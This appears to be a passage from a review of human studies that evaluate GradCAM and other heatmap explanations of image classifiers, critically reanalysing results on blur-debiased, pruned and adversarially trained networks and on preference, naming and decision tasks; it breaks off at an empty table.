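In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) studied blurred photographs, such as those from a camera that blurs its pictures for privacy. When an ordinary network classifies a blurred photograph, its GradCAM heatmap often shifts away from the object, even if the label is still right. The team trained a second network on blurred photographs to give the correct label and to produce the same heatmap that the ordinary network had produced for the sharp version.

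In the first study, 32 crowdworkers each judged ten photographs. For each one, they first marked the important parts of the sharp photograph on a 5 by 5 grid. They then saw a sharp, weakly blurred or strongly blurred version with three heatmaps side by side, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each heatmap represented the label.

| Heatmap | Rating, weak blur | Rating, strong blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
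| Ordinary network, sharp photograph | about 7.8 | about 7.8 |
| Network trained on blur and heatmaps, blurred photograph | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary network, blurred photograph | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The two networks ranked in the same order when their heatmaps were compared with the grid cells people had marked. For blurred photographs, the ordinary network's heatmaps matched people's marks only 21% to 44% as well as they did for the sharp versions. For the trained network's heatmaps, the figure was 69% to 79%. People marked the cells before seeing any heatmap, so the heatmaps couldn't have influenced their marks.

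A second study showed 155 other workers one heatmap at a time and revealed the sharp photograph only afterwards. The workers again rated the trained network's heatmaps about two points higher than the ordinary network's, at 7.7 against 5.6 under weak blur and 6.4 against 4.4 under strong blur. They also found the trained network's heatmaps more helpful. On a scale from −3 to +3, its heatmaps averaged 1.56 against the ordinary network's 0.15 under weak blur, and 0.60 against −0.49 under strong blur.

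The gap is large and appeared in both studies, but it could come from heatmap training, training on blurred photographs, or both. The poorly rated heatmaps came from a network that never saw blurred photographs in training. The team also trained a network on blurred photographs without the heatmap target, but didn't show people its heatmaps. In the team's automatic comparison, that network's heatmaps still drifted, which suggests that the target mattered.

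Zhang and colleagues measure "faithful", a word in their paper's title, as similarity to the ordinary network's heatmap for the sharp photograph. This is different from accuracy about what a network used. They write that the drifting heatmaps truly reflect the ordinary network's reasoning. If they are right, people gave their lowest ratings to heatmaps that correctly showed a network relying on the wrong part of a blurred picture. The team also warns that someone could misuse the technique by retraining an unfair model so that its explanations merely look fair.

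### Pruned classifiers

Comparing pruned versions of a network is a finer test of people's judgment, because the versions differ only in how many parameters remain. Merkle and colleagues began with a VGG-16 that was 97% accurate on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. They repeatedly removed the parameters closest to zero from its convolutional layers and retrained what was left. They expected a simpler network to be easier to explain.

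In the pre-study, people compared heatmaps from the unpruned network with heatmaps from two extremes of pruning, a half-size network and one compressed 32-fold. Excluding "equally reasonable" answers, people shown colour overlays preferred the half-size network to the unpruned one by 53.4% to 46.6%, and the unpruned one to the 32-fold version by 52.9% to 47.1%. With occlusion maps, the same preferences held by 55.0% to 45.0% and 54.2% to 45.8%. People favoured the network with the higher test accuracy in both comparisons, as light pruning had slightly raised accuracy and heavy pruning had lowered it.

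If all the answers were independent, chance would typically move these percentages by 1 to 1.5 points. The leads are larger than that, so they are probably not just noise, though the true uncertainty is greater because workers judged many photographs and each photograph got several answers. Even if the leads are real, they are small. With a lead of 53.4% to 46.6%, almost half of the answers that picked a side went against the majority.

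In Experiment 1, the team dropped the 32-fold network and compared the unpruned, half-size, 4-fold and 8-fold networks in all six possible pairs. For each pair, workers saw overlays for 500 photographs and gave five answers per photograph, for a total of 15,000 answers. The scale now had five points, from −2 (clearly less reasonable) to +2 (clearly more reasonable).

| Pair | Network ahead | Average lead |
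| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned and half-size | Half-size | 0.0128 |
| Unpruned and 4-fold | 4-fold | 0.0104 |
| Unpruned and 8-fold | 8-fold | 0.0272 |
| Half-size and 4-fold | Half-size | 0.0036 |
| Half-size and 8-fold | Half-size | 0.0048 |
| 4-fold and 8-fold | 8-fold | 0.0232 |

The largest possible lead is 2 points. The half-size network led the 4-fold one by 0.0036, a total of nine points across 2,500 answers. Answers about the same photograph typically differed from their average by about 1 point, so chance alone would move an average of 2,500 answers by about 0.02. None of the six leads is clearly larger than that, which suggests that workers had no detectable overall preference among these four networks.

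Workers' agreement on individual photographs was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.086, so the average near zero can't be the result of many strong preferences cancelling out across photographs. Some photographs did produce strong reactions. All five workers agreed on one golf ball, for example, where the 4-fold network's heat covered the whole ball and the 8-fold network's covered only parts of the ball and the tee.

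Merkle and colleagues conclude from these figures that pruning to half, a quarter or an eighth of the original size seems to help, since all three pruned networks finished ahead of the unpruned one. They also describe the results as not transitive, because the eighth-size network beat the unpruned one by more than the half-size network did, yet lost to the half-size network head to head. However, the winners in the table do form a consistent order, with the half-size network first, then the eighth-size, the quarter-size and the unpruned. Only the sizes of the leads are inconsistent, and leads this small would be expected to vary.

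The team gave each network an "explainability index", the average of all answers about that network across its three comparisons.

| Network | Comparisons won | Explainability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 0 of 3 | −0.0168 |
| Half-size | 3 of 3 | 0.0071 |
| 4-fold | 1 of 3 | −0.0055 |
| 8-fold | 2 of 3 | 0.0152 |

The index ranks the 8-fold network first, even though the half-size network won all of its comparisons. The index adds up the leads, so two wins by 0.02 or 0.03 outweigh three narrower ones. Adding up the leads would be fine if they were reliable, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that 8-fold compression gives the best explanations by this subjective measure depends on this ranking.

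The pre-study and Experiment 1 both compared the unpruned network with the half-size one, and the results are a further reason for caution. If a choice counts as one point and a tie as zero, the half-size network led by 0.042 in the pre-study. It led by only 0.013 in Experiment 1, even though a clear preference there counted as two points. The two results are compatible, given the uncertainty in each, but together they suggest a very small effect.

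Automatic studies of pruning find larger changes, but they don't agree on how much pruning is best. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, used the same ten classes with a ResNet-18 and removed up to 70% of its parameters. They used two kinds of pixel-level map instead of GradCAM: plain gradients, which record how fast the class score changes with each pixel, and Integrated Gradients, which average these gradients over a series of steps from a blank image to the full one.

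Plain gradients were most concentrated on a few pixels when the team removed about 10% of the parameters. They were most faithful at about 20%, judged by how quickly accuracy fell when the software removed the top-ranked pixels. For Integrated Gradients, faithfulness hardly changed up to 20% and was highest at 50% to 70%. Both kinds of map looked better focused on the object at 10% to 30%, and background noise began to return at 50%.

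The two studies tested pruning levels that hardly overlap. In the pruned layers, Merkle and colleagues' half-size network had lost 50% of its parameters, and the 4-fold, 8-fold and 32-fold networks had lost 75%, 87.5% and 97%. The lightest pruning they showed to people was therefore at the level where Suwal and colleagues saw the maps getting noisier again. If the ResNet-18 results apply to VGG-16 and GradCAM, which is uncertain, a human study might find a clearer benefit at 10% or 20% pruning, but nobody has asked people about that range.

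Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual patterns the network relied on most for the class "parachute". With light pruning, these were still mostly canopies and sky. From 30% pruning onward, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy was still 84%. GradCAM might not reveal such a change, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not which patterns the network has merged.

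In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used GradCAM on networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. They measured how much the hottest 20% of each heatmap before pruning overlapped with the hottest 20% after. When they removed the smallest parameters without retraining, the heatmaps stayed almost the same until high compression, when both the heatmaps and accuracy changed abruptly. The heatmaps changed much more gradually with SNIP, a pruning method that keeps the parameters that most affect the network's training error.

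The team traced the abrupt change to the gradients that GradCAM uses to weight the feature maps. In networks with 95% of their parameters removed, at least 99% of these gradients were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the unpruned networks. The feature maps were still active, but GradCAM gave them almost no weight, so its heatmaps became weak and diffuse. People who compared such a heatmap with the original network's heatmap would no doubt prefer the original, but partly because GradCAM had stopped working properly.

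This probably happened less in Merkle and colleagues' study, because they retrained their networks after each round of pruning. Khalid and colleagues also retrained after SNIP, so some of the difference between their two methods may be due to retraining. Merkle and colleagues leave the effect of pruning on GradCAM's internal steps for future work, so the small preference against the 32-fold network could be due to worse evidence, a less faithful heatmap, or both.

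### Adversarially trained classifiers

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training trains a network on such images so that it mislabels fewer of them. It also tends to make heatmaps of the network's plain gradients look much cleaner, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* whether people notice the difference.

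One study compared three versions of the same network, trained with ordinary training, adversarial training, or adversarial training plus a smoothing step that blurs the feature maps early in the network. The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision, not crowdworkers. Each judged plain-gradient maps from all three networks for 20 small pictures. Half the pictures came from Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) and half from CIFAR-10 (objects and animals in colour).

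Participants rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same picture side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
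| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

A difference of about one point on a five-point scale is much larger than any difference in the pruning experiments. Part of the reason is surely that plain gradients from an ordinary network look like static, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Participants often described these maps as "too noisy", and they praised the smoothed ones for matching the object without much noise.

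People's choices also separated the two adversarially trained networks far more than the trust ratings did. More than twice as many people chose the smoothed version as chose the other, although the trust ratings differed by only 0.06. A small difference can produce a lopsided vote if most people notice it, because they choose the better map however slight its advantage. The two questions were also worded differently, which may explain some of the gap.

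People gave the highest trust ratings to maps from networks that made about twice as many mistakes on normal pictures as the ordinary network. In the AlexNet and VGG-16 study, by contrast, people favoured the more accurate network. Participants' comments suggest that they were judging how noisy the maps were and how well they fit the object. The networks they preferred were much better on attacked pictures, with about 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 5% for the ordinary network. That might well make them more trustworthy to someone who cares about attacks, but participants couldn't have seen it in the maps.

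The faithfulness score measures how much the network's output drops when the software removes the highest-ranked pixels. With adversarial training, it rose a little on CIFAR-10 and fell a little on Fashion-MNIST, while the ratings rose sharply. A comparable gain in faithfulness therefore can't explain the preference, at least on this measure. Smoothing may also directly make a map look better, since a plain gradient passes back through the blurring step to reach the pixels.

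The study's main limitation for comparing classifiers with GradCAM is that it used plain gradients. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) give good reason to think this matters in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. For each pair, they made maps with up to nine methods for 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly. They then measured whether each map's peak fell on the labelled object and how well a box drawn around the map's hot area matched the object's box.

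With gradient methods, the adversarially trained networks did significantly better on both measures. With GradCAM and its predecessor CAM, there was no significant difference, and the heatmaps from the two kinds of network looked similar for most photographs. Each network used the same evidence whichever method produced the heatmap, so the advantage depended on how the method displayed that evidence. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't produce the pixel-level noise that adversarial training reduces.

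Automatic scores suggest that the preference for the adversarially trained networks in Bhusal and colleagues' study would probably have been much weaker if people had judged GradCAM heatmaps of the same three networks. A human study could prove this prediction wrong, but researchers should still be slow to conclude that one classifier "has better explanations" from a study with a single heatmap method.

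Nourelahi and colleagues also found that higher accuracy didn't go with better localisation. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate of the ordinary networks, at 77.14%, but didn't have the best localisation scores. So both automatic scores and human preferences give some reason to doubt that the more accurate of two classifiers always has the more plausible heatmaps.

Two other popular automatic scores, Insertion and Deletion, are poorly suited to comparing classifiers. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds the top-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion starts from the full image, removes the top-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the probability falls. Ordinary networks always did better on Insertion, and adversarially trained ones always did better on Deletion. This seems to be because adversarially trained networks assign lower probabilities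 in general, which lowers both scores, and a low score is bad on Insertion but good on Deletion. Across the networks, average confidence correlated with the Deletion score at 0.88, almost regardless of the heatmaps.

The same problem might affect other scores that track a network's output as pixels are removed, including the faithfulness scores in Bhusal and colleagues' study. A difference of 0.01 or 0.03 in such a score is hard to interpret when the two networks differ in confidence.

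### What a preference can show

A preference study measures plausibility for one group of people, one heatmap method and one set of images. The result can be useful in itself, for instance to a company that plans to show heatmaps to its customers and wants to know which ones they will find convincing.

People's preference for one classifier's heatmaps can also be a first clue about the evidence each classifier uses. If two networks share an architecture and a heatmap method, and people consistently prefer one network's heatmaps on images chosen without regard to the outcome, a difference in evidence is a reasonable explanation. Zunino and colleagues come closest to this design, except in how they chose images, and their test on sketches and paintings supports this explanation in a way that votes can't.

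People's votes for a heatmap don't show that it is faithful to what the classifier computes, and Selvaraju and colleagues argue that an explanation typically becomes less faithful as it becomes easier to interpret. A completely faithful explanation would describe the entire network and be impossible to read, so any readable heatmap leaves something out. People may therefore prefer the heatmaps that leave out the most inconvenient parts of the network's computation.

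People may also prefer a heatmap that isn't useful. In Zhang and colleagues' second study, people rated the trained network's heatmaps as more helpful for strongly blurred photographs, but these heatmaps didn't help them label the photographs any better.

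## Studies in which people name the class from the region alone

In a naming study, people see only the evidence region and name the object, so each answer is right or wrong. If most people recognise a church from the region that counted most toward "church", that region contains something people also associate with churches. To compare two classifiers, researchers show people each classifier's regions from the same photographs and count the correct answers for each.

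In a related design, people match heatmaps to classes. They may see one heatmap and say which of two objects it belongs to, or see heatmaps for several classes and pick the one for the correct class. The researcher chooses the class for each heatmap, so these questions also have a known answer.

### Two objects in one photograph

Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two kinds of labelled object and made a separate map for each kind. They showed the maps to 43 crowdworkers and asked which of the two objects each map depicted. The study compared four methods of making the maps, which were Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution (another pixel-level method), each used alone and multiplied by a GradCAM heatmap. It collected nine answers per map for 90 pairs of photograph and object, or 810 answers per method.

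Workers named the right object 61.23% of the time with Guided GradCAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. They were right 53.33% of the time with Deconvolution alone and 61.23% when it was combined with GradCAM.

Workers who guess between two objects are right 50% of the time on average. They do no better with a map that looks the same for both objects, because always naming the more conspicuous one is also right half the time. Workers named the correct object for about 61% of Guided GradCAM maps, only 11 percentage points better than guessing. The 17-point lead over Guided Backpropagation looks more impressive partly because that method scored below chance.

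Selvaraju and colleagues find Guided Backpropagation's maps more attractive than Deconvolution's, but workers were worse at identifying the object in them. This is consistent with the team's preference test, where Guided Backpropagation's maps accounted for most of VGG-16's lead over AlexNet. The naming test also used maps from both networks, but the team reported only the combined results, so these figures compare the methods and not the classifiers.

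### Pruned classifiers

Merkle and colleagues compared classifiers this way in their Experiment 2. They made occlusion maps from the unpruned VGG-16 and four pruned versions for 500 photographs, 50 from each Imagenette class. A worker saw one map, with 90% of the photograph hidden, next to a list of the ten classes and the option "I don't know / None of the above". The team replaced "tench" with "fish" and "English springer" with "dog" so that workers didn't need to know species or breeds.

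The paper's total of 7,500 answers must be a mistake. Five maps for each of 500 photographs make 2,500 tasks, and five people answered each one, which makes 12,500 answers. The paper's detailed tables also add up to 2,500 answers per network. Adding 12,500 to the 10,000 answers from the pre-study and the 15,000 from Experiment 1 gives the 37,500 that the team reports for the whole project.

| Network | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct, among answers that named a class |
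| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% | 95.2% |
| Half-size | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% | 94.9% |
| 4-fold compression | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% | 93.9% |
| 8-fold compression | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% | 93.8% |
| 32-fold compression | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% | 94.8% |

People gave 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 with the half-size network's maps than with the unpruned network's, a difference chance could easily produce. The three smaller networks scored four to five percentage points lower than these two. That drop is probably real, because chance would typically change the difference between two networks by about one point, or somewhat more because several people judged each map.

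The last column, calculated from the other three, shows where the drop came from. When workers named a class, they were right about 94% or 95% of the time for every network. Heavier pruning produced more regions that people couldn't recognise, but hardly any more that misled them. Merkle and colleagues suggest that a map that explains nothing is better than one that suggests the wrong class.

The change in accuracy from the unpruned network to the 8-fold one also varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 77.6% for fish and from 88.0% to 76.4% for parachutes, but rose from 90.0% to 97.2% for dogs and from 85.2% to 89.6% for churches. It fell in the other six classes, so the overall drop doesn't depend on fish and parachutes alone. But a study that used mostly furry animals could have concluded that pruning helps.

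Workers agreed far more than in the preference experiments. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.74 and 0.80 for the five networks, compared with 0.086 in Experiment 1. Agreement was high largely because the photographs show ten different objects that most people recognise. High agreement means the answers contain less noise, but it doesn't make recognition a better measure of a classifier's evidence.

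### Two verdicts on pruning

The 8-fold network had the highest explainability index in the preference experiment but the lowest accuracy in the naming experiment. Merkle and colleagues treat preference as the subjective side of explainability and naming accuracy as the objective side, and recommend mild pruning as a "sweet spot" that does reasonably well on both.

However, the two experiments barely conflict, since the preference experiment found no clear difference between the networks and the naming experiment found a moderate one. In the pre-study, people slightly preferred the unpruned network to the one pruned 32-fold, and the naming results also favor the unpruned network. On the sweet spot, the naming results are good evidence that halving the network does little or no harm to recognition, but not that it helps.

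One photograph of a person with a chainsaw suggests why naming might reveal differences that preferences miss. One of five workers recognised the chainsaw from the unpruned network's region, four did from the half-size network's, and all five did from the 4-fold network's. Nobody recognised it from the 8-fold or 32-fold network's region, and everyone who missed it chose "I don't know". According to Merkle and colleagues, the regions that failed showed more of the person's pose and a tree, while the half-size and especially the 4-fold network's regions showed the saw.

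In the preference experiments, workers saw the whole photograph and its label. If they know the picture shows a chainsaw, a heatmap that highlights the arms holding it can look reasonable. In the naming test, workers see only the highlighted region, and the arms alone could be holding anything. The naming test is therefore harder on heatmaps that highlight context, whether or not that context is sensible evidence.

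The differences between the networks could also be somewhat larger than measured. Merkle and colleagues showed the maps in random order but don't report preventing a worker from seeing several networks' regions for the same photograph. A worker who recognised the chainsaw once could later name it from a much worse region.

### Picking the right heatmap out of four

A study can also keep people from answering from their own knowledge by showing the photograph but hiding the class names, as *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did. It showed crowdworkers four GradCAM heatmaps for the same photograph, each for a different class, and asked which one belonged to the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

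The team ran the test with 50 workers on photographs of birds, using a ResNet-50 that was 81.0% accurate at distinguishing species, and with another 50 on ImageNet. Each worker judged ten photographs, five the classifier had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled. The heatmaps were for the classifier's four highest-scoring classes when its label was correct, and for its three highest-scoring classes and the true class when it was wrong. Workers also had to say which class they thought the classifier had predicted.

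| Photographs | Picked the correct class's heatmap | Picked the predicted class's heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, classifier right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, classifier right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the classifier was right, the true species and the predicted species were the same, and workers did about equally well on both questions. When it misidentified a bird, they did no better than chance at identifying the true species, but more than half of them could tell which species it had predicted. Faithful heatmaps should produce roughly this result, because a classifier that mistakes one gull for another has, by its own standards, more evidence for the wrong gull, and GradCAM has no access to the true label.

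The high score for correct predictions is harder to interpret, because workers may have relied on how red the heatmaps were. According to its supplementary material, *HIVE* scaled the four heatmaps together, which preserved their differences in intensity. In a ResNet, the heatmap values for a class, before GradCAM removes the negative ones, add up to the class score apart from a constant. The predicted class has the highest score, so its heatmap will usually be the reddest of the four. A worker who always picked the reddest heatmap would do well whenever the classifier was right, without considering which parts of the image were red.

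The location of the heat often gave workers little help in choosing a class. For correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the heatmap's peak fell on the object 95% of the time for the predicted class and 93% of the time for the runner-up. For birds, the figures were 92% and 74%. The larger difference may have helped workers with the birds, but Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between workers' choices and scores of this kind.

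This test would therefore need some changes to compare two classifiers. If heatmaps share a colour scale, a classifier with a larger gap between its first and second choices could score higher just because its top heatmap stands out more. Scaling each heatmap separately would remove that cue. The four classes should also be the same for both classifiers, since a gull is harder to tell from a tern than from an owl. As in the preference studies, the photographs should be ones that both classifiers label correctly.

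### Objects and scenes

The kind of photograph can matter as much as the heatmap method. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), Müller, Thoß and colleagues ran timed naming experiments in a laboratory, with 24 participants in each. They used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Participants saw a class name for one second, then a region covering 5% of a photograph, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

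The regions came from four sources. Two were heatmap methods, GradCAM and XRAI, applied to the same ResNet-152. XRAI divides the photograph into pieces along visible edges and scores each piece. The other two were eye-tracking records and hand-drawn outlines from an earlier study, in which 25 people looked at or drew around the parts of the photograph they found relevant.

In the first experiment, the wrong labels could be any of the other five classes, so participants could often answer by elimination. Someone who saw a dark square might not recognise it as a computer screen, but would know that it wasn't part of a desert. In the second experiment, the wrong label was always the other class of the same kind, such as "dining room" for an office. These are its error rates:

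| Source of the region | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

For indoor scenes, GradCAM's regions were as easy to recognise as those chosen by people. For objects, GradCAM's regions led to more errors than those from any other source, and answers took 1,059 milliseconds on average, compared with 828 for drawings. GradCAM often highlighted the base of a lighthouse or windmill and some of its surroundings, leaving out the more recognisable top. In dining rooms, it tended to highlight the dishes on the table, while XRAI highlighted things like chair seats and windows, which could be in almost any room. For landscapes, GradCAM's error rate didn't differ significantly from that of any other source.

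Afterwards, 32 of the participants rated how well each region depicted its class, from 1 to 10. The ratings followed the same pattern, with GradCAM scoring lower than XRAI for objects (6.7 versus 8.6) and higher for indoor scenes (7.2 versus 4.5).

The experiments compare methods on one network, but two classifiers could easily differ in the same way. If one tends to use whole scenes and the other single objects, the choice of photographs could determine which scores higher.

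The elimination problem also affects the pruning results. Imagenette's ten classes have little in common, and dogs are the only class with fur, so a patch of fur is enough to answer "dog". This may be why people recognised dogs from up to 97.2% of the regions. If the list had included other furry animals, such as foxes and cats, people would have needed regions that show what distinguishes a dog from them.

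### A recognisable region and a popular heatmap

In their study of MorphoSHAP, Prabhakaran and colleagues gave the same participants both kinds of task and used regions of equal area for all four methods. Participants first saw a heatmap and the region cut out from it, and chose one of four classes or "Not sure". They then saw the full photograph, its label and the heatmaps from all four methods, and selected the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

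| Method | Named the object correctly | Share of preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

The fourth method, PartitionSHAP, had the lowest recognition rate, at 81.6%. GradCAM's two-point lead over MorphoSHAP is too small to mean much, because it amounts to about five answers. The paper reports 976 trials, or fewer than 250 per method (though 43 people judging 20 photographs each would give only 860 in total). People recognised objects about equally well with these two methods, but they preferred MorphoSHAP's heatmaps four times as often as GradCAM's.

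MorphoSHAP's heatmaps follow the outlines of shapes in the photograph, while GradCAM's are blurred patches. When people see the whole photograph, they probably prefer the heatmap that fits the object closely. The regions were also small parts of the heatmaps, so the two tasks didn't test quite the same thing. People could similarly prefer one classifier's heatmaps to another's but name the class equally well from both. Participants named objects slightly faster with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.78 seconds, but the differences between methods weren't statistically significant.

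### What makes a region easy to name

Merkle and colleagues gave every region the same area, so size can't explain the differences between their networks. But a region of that size may still contain the whole of a small object, which people will recognise whichever part the classifier used. Suppose a classifier identifies dogs only by their ears. GradCAM's coarse grid spreads the heat over most of the head, and people correctly answer "dog" because they see the eyes and muzzle, which the classifier ignored.

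People can also fail to name the class when the classifier has used good evidence. Herring gulls have pink legs and yellow-legged gulls have yellow ones. If a classifier uses this difference, the region may show little more than a pair of legs, and most crowdworkers couldn't name the bird from that. A classifier that uses the whole gull would do better in the test even if it confused the two species more often. Recruiting birdwatchers would help in this case, but experts wouldn't help if the classifier used a cue that people haven't noticed yet.

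People may also share the classifier's shortcuts. If workers chose between "waterbird" and "landbird" for the Waterbirds photographs, most would answer "waterbird" when shown a region containing only a pond. They would usually be right, but like the classifier, they would be relying on the background. A naming test can detect this shortcut only if it includes photographs in which the shortcut fails, such as a waterbird on land.

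Making a heatmap easier to match to its class can make it less faithful. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied models such as CLIP, which score how well an image fits a text prompt. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For a photograph of a horse and a dog, the heatmap for "sheep" may highlight those animals. The team attributes this to overlap between the lists for different words. Pairs of ImageNet class names had an average similarity of 0.59, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap.

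Orthogonal Semantic Projection is a method that removes the part of a prompt's list of numbers that overlaps with related concepts and makes the heatmap from the rest. A study with 200 participants tested it on 1,500 heatmaps. The heatmaps came from 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects, and from five heatmap methods, including GradCAM, with and without the projection. Participants answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" With the projection, they identified the class more accurately and reported more confidence in their answers and more trust in the explanations.

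But CLIP computes its score from the full list. If the horse raises the score for "sheep", the original heatmap was right to highlight it, and the clearer heatmap explains a prompt that CLIP didn't use. People's better answers show that the new heatmaps are more distinctive, which was the purpose of the projection, but they can't show that the heatmaps describe the model more accurately.

A more direct check is to give the region to the classifier as well. Müller and colleagues tested their 365-class ResNet-152 this way. For indoor scenes, the correct class was never among its top five predictions when it was given only 5% of the photograph, regardless of where the region came from. People shown GradCAM's regions for the same scenes were wrong only 6.0% of the time. For objects, the correct class was in the top five for 30% of GradCAM's regions, 50% of XRAI's and 80% of the regions people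 had drawn.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because they only had to accept or reject one label, and the network had never learned to handle photographs that are 95% black. But the network did better on indoor scenes as the regions grew, which suggests that it needed more of the room than people did. People could recognise a dining room from just a dish on a table, while the network couldn't, even though its own heatmap had highlighted the dish.

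## Studies in which people use heatmaps to make a decision

In a decision study, participants use heatmaps to do a task that depends on understanding the classifier, such as choosing the better of two classifiers, predicting a classifier's answer or spotting a mistake. Such a task is needed because people may like a heatmap, or recognise the object in it, without learning anything about the classifier. If some participants do the same task without heatmaps, researchers can compare the two groups to measure how much the heatmaps helped.

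### Choosing the better classifier

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people to choose between two ResNet-18 networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so it was in effect a car detector. The team chose this crude fault because heatmaps that don't help people spot it are unlikely to help with subtler ones.

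All 42 participants had some experience with machine learning. They first studied 32 example photographs with both networks' answers and confidence. They then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new photographs, and answered three questions about which network a company should use. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the first network's answer.

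One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a photograph) or "oracle" maps, either on the examples only or on the test questions as well. The team designed the oracle maps so that anyone who worked out the pattern could tell which network was right. If a network detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the photograph had none. Otherwise, it highlighted some other object.

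| Heatmap | Better network, maps on examples only | Better network, maps throughout | Effect of blur, maps on examples only | Effect of blur, maps throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

Without heatmaps, people were right 67.8% of the time about the networks and 56.9% of the time about the blur. No group differed significantly from these figures after a correction for multiple comparisons. The group that came closest to a significant difference saw SmoothGrad maps throughout and was right less often than people without heatmaps, at 48.9%.

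These results are only weak evidence that heatmaps don't help, because each group had about six people. The reported margins of error, roughly 10 percentage points, match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. But each person gave 15 answers about the networks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the study could easily have missed a ten-point gain from GradCAM.

People shown the oracle map had the answer in front of them and still got a quarter of the questions wrong, so even a map with all the necessary information can fail if people don't know how to read it. One participant concluded that a network responded to "long horizontal smears".

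Only the oracle maps helped people describe the networks more accurately, and only in the first task, although the paper's abstract credits explanations in general. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with GradCAM or SmoothGrad. In the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a "no" answer. Only three of the 24 with GradCAM or SmoothGrad did, perhaps because the maps drew their attention away from the answers.

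These findings seem to conflict with GradCAM's original trust test, in which crowdworkers rated VGG-16 as more reliable than the less accurate AlexNet, but the two studies measured different things. The trust test averaged ratings over many photographs, so a mild general preference for VGG-16 was enough to produce a clear result. Im and colleagues asked participants which network would be right on a particular photograph, and the more accurate network is sometimes wrong.

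The trust test used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers could compare the networks only by their maps. Im and colleagues showed all participants examples of the networks' answers. People were right about two thirds of the time with these examples alone, so the study tested whether heatmaps improved on that. The sharpness of the Guided GradCAM maps in the trust test may also have favoured VGG-16. The two ResNet-18 networks used by Im and colleagues shared an architecture, so their maps offered no such cue.

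Expertise probably does not explain the difference, since the participants who gained nothing from heatmaps were the ones who knew about machine learning. Group size may explain some of it, because all 54 workers in the trust test compared the same two networks.

### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, ran a larger online experiment with 168 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from one of three methods (GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME) for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 12 classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated the network's accuracy on that class. They then predicted which of six other photographs the network would label correctly.

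| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
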